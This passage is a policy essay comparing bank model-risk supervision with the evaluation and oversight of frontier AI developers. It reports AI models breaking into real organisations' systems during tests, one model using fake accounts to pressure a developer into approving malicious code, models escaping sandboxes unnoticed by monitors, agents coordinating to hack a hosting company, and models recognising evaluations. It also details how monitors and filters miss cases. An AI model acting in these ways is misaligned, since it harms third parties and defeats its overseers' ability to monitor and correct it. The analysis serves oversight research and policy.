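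Banks also wanted supervisors with more AI expertise. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), which represents retail banks, asked the White House science office for a risk-based approach to models and for agency staff who understood AI well enough to drop "ungrounded concerns". Shortening the guidance does not give staff that expertise. It may make the problem worse, since an examiner who lacks both expertise and written guidance must rely on her own instincts.

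British experience suggests that the burden of rules depends on more than their length or breadth. SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than SR 11-7 did, yet several firms at the Bank of England's roundtables called it pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The firms were probably being somewhat polite to their own supervisor, but they weren't merely being polite, since they complained in the same meetings that traditional validation would not last.

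### Have examiners lost their leverage?

Critics of the new approach want the agencies or Congress to reverse it. In September, state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies that had excluded agentic AI from their guidance (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on the agencies to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, out of concern that examiners could not keep up with AI-enabled attacks on banks.

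The older cases only partly support the critics. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had SR 11-7 throughout and still relied mostly on advisories and observations, so giving examiners leverage isn't enough if they don't use it. But one reason they held back was that they believed they needed more proof, and the rules now require it.

Examiners are still asking about AI. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Neither contradicts the critics' complaint, which is about what happens after an examiner finds a problem.

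The agencies could test the complaint by comparing banks on either side of the $30 billion threshold. Banks just below it have lost the model guidance almost entirely, while banks just above it have kept a looser version. If weaker guidance leads to worse models, the gap between predicted and actual defaults should widen more after April 2026 at the banks below the threshold. But few banks are near $30 billion, so one bank's bad year could hide any effect of the guidance. Two-year default estimates made in late 2026 also can't be checked until late 2028.

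## Applying the tests for bank models to frontier AI models

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, and the OCC's November framework gives examiners questions to ask about it but sets no expectations for banks. Frontier model evaluators, the public or private bodies that test these models or review developers' safety claims, have to judge it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A bank examiner would call these validation, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

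A developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resembles both a bank and a bank's supplier. Its staff use the models for their own work, including research on the next models, and it also sells them to customers whose uses it doesn't choose. Bank examiners' methods mostly fit the developer's role as a bank better than its role as a supplier.

### Listing the models

A frontier developer has far fewer important models to list than a large bank. The model most likely to be missing from the list is one that only the staff use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers such a model, Model 2. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator who worked from the company's public products would have missed its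 most capable model.

The banking method transfers well here. An examiner finds missing models by starting from the bank's decisions, and an evaluator can start from the developer's computers, because every use of a model takes computing time. Suppose the developer's chips generated 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in a month, and the uses on its list account for 9.4 trillion. The developer has to explain the other 6%, just as Metro Bank should have had to explain its missing payments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let outsiders look at internal use, in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

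The inventory should record deployments as well as models, with one line for each combination of model, users, tools and safeguards. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. An inventory of models alone would not have revealed the gap, because the models were listed and the filters existed. With a separate line for the contractors' chats, the inventory would have shown that they had no filter.

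The comparison with banks is weaker when the list of models is wrong. People refused by an unlisted credit model can complain, but an unlisted internal model may affect nobody outside the company until something goes badly wrong. The evaluator may also have no rule to hold the developer to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what twelve developers had committed to do in their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Someone still has to compare the commitments with the list of deployments, which is how the PRA caught banks that ranked AI models lower than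 their own policies allowed.

### What the model is for

SR 11-7 asked for a written statement of a model's purpose. Misuse is half of its definition of model risk, and nobody can identify misuse without knowing the proper use. The car loan scorecard is only for car loans, but a frontier model can draft a will, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so any statement of its purpose would be too vague to test against.

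Developers instead list the harms a model must not cause. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model with access to important systems acting against its developer's intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, the company identifies eight pathways to catastrophe, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

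The list has the same weakness as TD Bank's monitoring scenarios, which covered only the schemes someone had thought of. Anthropic argues that its list is sufficient. An evaluator can check this by trying to match every known incident to a pathway. In several incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into strangers' computer systems while carrying out tests, and these incidents don't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. They don't refute the list, because nothing catastrophic came of them, but they suggest that future failures may also fall outside it.

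For the developer's own uses, the banking approach fits much better, because the developer decides what each agent may do. Sriram Nagaraj of the Cleveland Fed and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board, writing for themselves, adapt the formula banks use for expected credit losses. A bank multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount it has lent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, replace these with

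$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{harmful action}) \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

where the blast radius is how much a harmful action can reach. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, repairs cost $2,000 for each affected system, and the agent can reach 5 systems. The expected harm is 10 cents per action. If the developer lets the same agent update 5,000 systems, it is $100. As with the card model that outgrew its tier, the risk has grown a thousandfold and the model is unchanged. So the tier should depend on the agent's permissions, and it should change when they do.

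This does not help much with the public product. If customers can switch 20 tools on or off, there are over a million combinations, and testers will cover very few of them. Nagaraj and Lee also find no analogue of bank capital. A bank can hold money to absorb larger credit losses than it expected, but a developer can't hold a reserve that would undo an irreversible harm.

### Soundness without a theory

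A validator who finds a negative weight on missed payments knows something is odd. Individual weights in a frontier model have no such meaning, and there is no accepted theory of what the inside of a well-behaved model should look like. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

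Anthropic's argument about its July models is based on several kinds of indirect evidence instead of theory. Earlier Anthropic models trained in similar ways had shown no severe, pervasive misalignment. This resembles a good record on loans from the same period and has the same weakness, because the next model may differ. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations. Its researchers also deliberately trained a model to misbehave and found the misbehaviour easy to spot. That is a better test, similar to running a method for explaining loan refusals on a scorecard whose reasons are already known.

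The argument depends most on a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to plan or do something harmful without leaving evidence. Much of that evidence is the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and a reader can't check steps that the model never wrote. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In one experiment, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed about six minutes' worth, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

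Bank supervisors accept models that nobody fully understands. The ECB allows machine learning in capital models if the bank can justify the complexity and explain the results approximately. It can allow this partly because banks see which borrowers default, and so learn within a few years whether a model's estimates were any good. An evaluator of frontier AI could also reasonably do without a theory of how the model works, but would then depend more on outcomes, and there are hardly any for the worst harms.

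### Outcomes analysis and rare harm

For common errors, outcomes analysis works much as it does at a bank. If a developer expects 3% of its model's software fixes to fail, it can count the failures and compare. Rare harm is the difficulty. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

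$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When $n$ is 1,000, $p$ is about 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times, it could fail as many as 30,000 times.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

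The same arithmetic applies to a scorecard, but a bank can tolerate the loss. If 30,000 extra borrowers default at $4,000 each, the bank loses $120 million, which is painful but has a known upper limit. If a frontier model fails 30,000 times, one failure might be a wrong date in an email and another might be working instructions for a weapon.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how much this matters. Its staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. They found three cases of it breaking into real organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. They later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude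 reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Both rates describe the same company's models, but the second is about 2,500 times lower because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm.

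The rate can be high in other conditions. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate in those conditions was probably between 10% and 36%.

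This incident also marks a difference from banking, because testing a frontier agent can hurt people and re-running a scorecard on old loans can't. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

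### An equivalent of sampling below the threshold

In money laundering detection, validators look for missed cases just below the alert threshold. Evaluators need to find the equivalent place to look when testing a frontier model.

The most literal version of the bank test would use the developer's own monitoring. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's August report, about half of the text from the company's internal agents passed through an automated monitor at some point. A second filter removed false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. With little extra work, the reviewers could also read ten cases a week from just below the filter's cut-off, or 520 in a year. If they found nothing, it would mean that the filter was wrongly dropping fewer than about 0.6% of the cases in that group.

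Evaluators can also estimate the chance of each step towards a harm and multiply those chances together. Suppose an agent does serious damage only if it finds a password it shouldn't use, then uses it, then hides that it did so, and each step happens 1% of the time once the previous one has happened. The full sequence would occur about once in a million runs, so testers would need about ten million runs to see ten cases. But they can test the second step starting from a point where the agent has already found the password, and the third from a point where it has used it. With 1,000 runs per step, or 3,000 in total, their estimate would probably be right to within a factor of three. Banks can't use this method to study defaults, because they can't restart a borrower halfway to one.

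The method finds only the routes that someone has imagined, a limit it shares with the list of eight pathways. It also assumes that milder misconduct comes before serious misconduct. A model that behaved perfectly until the one occasion that mattered would escape these tests, like a launderer who stays far below the threshold. The incidents so far look easier to catch. In the four cases it assessed in September, Anthropic found recklessness in pursuing a task and no attempt at concealment. The AISI case is less reassuring, because Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. But it did this where its testers' logs could record it, so evaluators can still count near misses.

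### When a model may recognise the test

A scorecard gives a real applicant and an invented one the same estimate if their data are the same, but a frontier model may recognize that it is being tested and respond differently. The closest parallel in the bank cases involved people, such as the U.S. Bank employees who told regulators about problems only when asked.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

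The 96% does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, or even that it can tell tests from real work. To find out whether it can, AISI would need the same figure for ordinary use. If the model also raised the possibility of a test in 95% of ordinary tasks, it would be suspicious in general, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

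A clean result can prove less than the number of trials suggests. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no failures, but in 960 of them the model considers that it might be in a test. Only the other 40 trials can show an evaluator how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise. Forty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, or 720,000 failures in 10 million uses, compared with 30,000 if all 1,000 trials counted. She can't be sure about those 40 either, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can presumably also notice a test without writing that down.

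Bad results are hard to interpret too. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Believing they were in a test probably made the models behave worse, so an evaluator can't assume that models always behave better when they think they are being tested.

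Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI exercise, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One way to find out would be to take a transcript of an ordinary task from real work, cut it just before a decision that matters, and let the new model continue. More realistic data generally makes tests harder to recognise, since inconsistent tool responses can reveal a test. However, the tighter internet controls that AISI adopted for safety after its incident probably make its tests easier to recognise.

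Bank examiners' partial answer is to rely less on staged tests. They mostly read files that the bank created before it knew which ones they would ask for, as DNB did with the files of 26 bunq customers. An evaluator could likewise give more weight to a random sample of transcripts from ordinary use than to any laboratory test. The answer is only partial because a loan file can't change because someone might read it, whereas AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. I still expect the transcripts to be better evidence, since a model that behaves well whenever someone might be watching would have to behave well nearly all the time.

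### Monitoring after release

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Typically, one frontier model reads another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raises alerts. This is close to transaction monitoring at banks, and the tests for bank models apply with few changes.

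An evaluator would first check completeness. Anthropic's first scan for hacking incidents missed a set of transcripts, and its staff noticed only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. Metro Bank and TD also discovered the size of their gaps while doing other work. The evaluator would then ask whether the filter finds only 50 cases a week or staff can read only that many, since U.S. Bank capped its alerts because of staffing. She would also test the monitoring with invented cases. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. After the incidents, Anthropic also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

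Evaluators can measure recall, which banks can't, because evaluators know about every attempt they provoke. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These figures show what the model can do when told to escape, but AISI has no figure for how often it would try unprompted.

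Even good monitoring is also less useful against harms that can't be undone. TD could review old payments and file reports years late, but if an agent copies a model's weights to a server abroad, an alert the next morning doesn't bring them back. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review can't intercept an irreversible action, no amount of detection substitutes for preventing it. This follows almost directly from their assumption, so the practical question is which actions a developer can hold until someone approves them. The OCC makes the same distinction between a person who approves each action and one who only watches.

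### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20, 2026, is an outside challenge to a developer's own safety case. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

In 2026, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had also provided an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the 2026 review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions.

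METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

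A good examiner reading a validation report asks whether the test would have come out differently if the model had been bad. Most of Anthropic's claims amount to "we looked and found nothing", and their value depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is seriously misaligned. If the developer's checks would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers her suspicion to about 1%. If they would catch it only 40% of the time, her suspicion falls to about 6%. METR questioned that detection rate, which it could do without testing the model. In this respect the banking method carried over very well.

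METR agreed because the model isn't capable enough. That reason is less reassuring than a good safeguard, which might keep working for longer, because it stops being true as models improve. The card approval model's low tier was similar, since it was correct while the model handled 1% of applications. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also published by METR, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A conclusion that the risk is low should therefore name a task and require a new assessment once a model can do it unaided, just as a bank's tier should have a condition for reassessment.

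In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its August report, writing that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

More access changed what METR could conclude, though the subject was different. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data to review the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D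 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers go faster. As a result, readers could check the reasoning of the light review better than that of the deep one.

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge required expertise, independence and standing. METR has the expertise. It reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work but does accept access and tokens from developers. Gyges (2026) questions its independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

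On standing, METR has a short record of getting things changed. Some of the vulnerabilities it found in the monitoring have been fixed, and Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts because METR needed them. The colleague who signed off U.S. Bank's validation reports achieved less, but neither of METR's results required Anthropic to delay or restrict a model.

Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, so METR's next reviews need not depend on the company's own account. Unlike a bank, which must admit its examiners, Anthropic grants this access voluntarily.

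## What staff and powers governments need to examine AI developers

Like METR, most government bodies that deal with frontier models can't insist on seeing a developer's records. Of those in the table, only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to test a model itself.

| Body or law | Access to the models | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) | Voluntary | Nothing |
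| AI Security Institute, AISI (UK) | Voluntary | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | Compulsory for general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, repairs, and restriction or withdrawal of a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | None | Published safety frameworks, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, and a summary every three months of risks from internal use |
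| Illinois's SB 315 | None for the state; outside auditors review developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

### Who examines frontier models today

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. It signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's 2023 order had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Trump signed his own order in June 2026, which led to a voluntary testing framework. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to the blogger Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*.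 Because this testing is tied to release, it does not cover models that only the developer's staff use.

Britain's AISI depends on developers' consent. It can find a serious fault before a release and tell the developer, but it can't order a delay.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, much stronger powers, and set August 2, 2026 as the date it could start using them. The office can demand documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code where necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. But the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would probably fall outside it.

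American states have mostly required reports. The Illinois audit requirement is the first of its kind in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### New York's office inside its bank supervisor

New York placed its AI office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), in the Department of Financial Services, the bank supervisor that investigated the Apple Card. The office reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference entry for the insurance industry.

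But DIGIT does not have a bank examiner's powers. Under the final law, as the law firm Wiley summarises it in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. DIGIT receives their reports, can write rules that add reporting duties, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Wiley lists no power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff, test a model or hold back a release.

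The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. IRMI notes that deception does not count in a test designed to provoke it.

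*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, most of them running an unreleased model. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the incident under New York's definition. Near misses are most of the evidence an evaluator will ever have about rare harms, and DIGIT could use its rule-making power to ask developers to report them.

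Developers' required quarterly summaries of risks from internal use may be more valuable, because they cover models the public never sees. Narayan proposes that New York share these confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. But a summary covers only what the developer chose to assess, and DIGIT has no obvious right to check it against the underlying records.

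The office is also new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September, a deputy director who had run compliance at an AI security company. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Federal policy could still undo the law and the bodies set up under it. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler's newspaper that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

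### The case for supervising developers like banks

A government could instead supervise AI developers much as it supervises large banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can get information that a company doesn't publish by reading internal documents, interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings. They also have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to stopping a product launch.

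Wills proposes that legislators ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first the supervisors would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

The argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows which rules to write. A fixed rule, such as a required score on a particular test, goes out of date quickly, and a developer can train its model to pass the test. Developers find it harder to prepare for a supervisor who can ask for anything. The DNB examiners had this advantage when they picked the files of unusual customers at bunq, but their choice also led bunq to complain that they had gone looking for faults.

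Evaluators also need frequent contact with developers. If a developer replaces its most capable internal model every three months, an evaluator who visits once a year sees only one model in four. Supervisors of large banks receive regular data, meet often with the banks, and occasionally study one subject in depth. For an AI developer, the regular data could include the share of internal use that passes through automated monitors and the number of alerts that staff reviewed. If either fell suddenly, the evaluator would call the developer that week.

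A team that stays with one firm also learns whom to ask and which explanations don't make sense. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. These teams don't have to work in the firm's offices. The OCC stations examiners at the largest banks, but British supervisors generally don't.

This kind of attention is expensive, so governments mostly reserve it for fields with few firms where accidents can do serious damage, such as large banks and nuclear power plants. Frontier AI fits that description for now, with perhaps half a dozen American companies near the front. These companies can also pay for the attention, as banks do through the fees that fund the OCC.

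In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. The strongest evidence that other regulation falls short is developers' internal use of models. Reporting laws can reveal that a developer has an internal model, but somebody still has to check what the developer reports about it. The record of bank supervision is much less encouraging on whether supervision could succeed.

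### Objections and replies

Supervision increases the risk of regulatory capture because supervisors have more discretion, which they can use to be lenient. A supervisor may hope for a job at the company, or may come to see things as its staff do after years of meetings. The gap between government and AI company pay is wide enough to make the first problem severe. Wills lists several remedies that bank and nuclear regulators use: moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a firm they supervised, examining the same subject at several firms at once, and making more than one agency responsible for each firm.

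These remedies have drawbacks. If a supervisor needs a year to understand a developer and rotates every five years, she spends a fifth of her time learning. A long waiting period before supervisors can join a developer will deter many of the people the agency most needs, because they expect to return to industry. Overlapping agencies slow decisions. Even within the Federal Reserve, the need for several offices to agree delayed the memorandum on Silicon Valley Bank.

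The second objection is that the public would see little of the supervisors' findings, as in banking. Promising AI developers confidentiality could even reduce what the public knows, because companies now publish risk reports and METR publishes its reviews of them. The fear of bank runs, the main reason for secrecy in banking, doesn't apply to AI developers. Trade secrets and security justify withholding some details, but not the number of findings, how long they stayed open, or whether a developer missed a deadline.

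New York has made a modest start by requiring DIGIT to produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on incidents from January 2028. The report should also include the number of models and deployments DIGIT's staff looked at. Without those numbers, the incident information will be as hard to interpret as the OCC's 17 findings on AI.

Governments would find it harder to recruit examiners than to fund them. As a rough budget, suppose an agency assigns 20 people to each of six developers, at $300,000 a person including overheads, and keeps a shared pool of 60 technical specialists at $700,000 each, for a total of $78 million. Another $22 million for computing and secure rooms makes $100 million a year, or about $17 million per developer. A company that only just reached New York's $500 million revenue threshold would pay about 3% of its revenue, and the largest developers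 would pay a far smaller share.

The objection that there are no agreed measures of AI risk is harder to answer. Part of the reply is Tarullo's point that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure either. Wills adds that uncertainty is a reason for flexible powers, because supervisors, unlike fixed rules, can adapt as they learn.

But according to Tarullo, bank capital and liquidity rules already reflect a judgement about how much risk society will accept in return for lending. Governments have made no comparable judgement about frontier AI, so an official who orders a developer to stop would have to decide both how large the risk is and how much risk is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that the proposals' measurement methods, thresholds and assessor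 institutions were much less developed than the parts about overriding state law.

This objection is weaker against the power to inspect than against the power to block. An agency can find that a filter was off for eleven months without a theory of catastrophic risk. It can also measure some proxies for that risk, such as the share of planted attacks that a developer's monitors catch. So a government could reasonably grant full inspection powers now and, until better measures exist, limit orders to stop a model to cases where the developer has broken a commitment or crossed a stated threshold.

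### The White House Accord and its auditors

The current American approach does not include a government examiner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

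The structure resembles the one SR 11-7 describes for banks, with model controls, validators, auditors and a board. In banking, examiners then check whether these people do their jobs. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also stressed at the signing that the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

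The administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the six companies (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

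Companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards to audit against are due. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could find that a company follows its standards perfectly even if they are weak. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their job is to "monitor model safety", a much larger task.

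The bank cases suggest asking who controls the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can end the review | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank's validator | The manager of the system under review | The same manager | The bank |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public where Anthropic allows it |
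| Bank examiner | The agency | The agency | The agency and the bank's board |

The accord's auditor is in a better position than U.S. Bank's validator because a direct line to independent directors makes it harder for a manager to delete an awkward slide, as U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer did. But at Silicon Valley Bank, the board's risk committee heard about years of breached limits, and the bank didn't fix the problem. The four layers and the December dates also don't require anyone to send an auditor's findings to the government.

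A company that chooses its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Suppose five qualified auditors would catch a serious fault 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. If the company picks the last, a faulty system has a 50% chance of getting a clean report. If an agency assigns one of the five at random, the chance is 30%. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, supports having an agency assign them (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). For a random set of factories, the environmental regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than misalignment.

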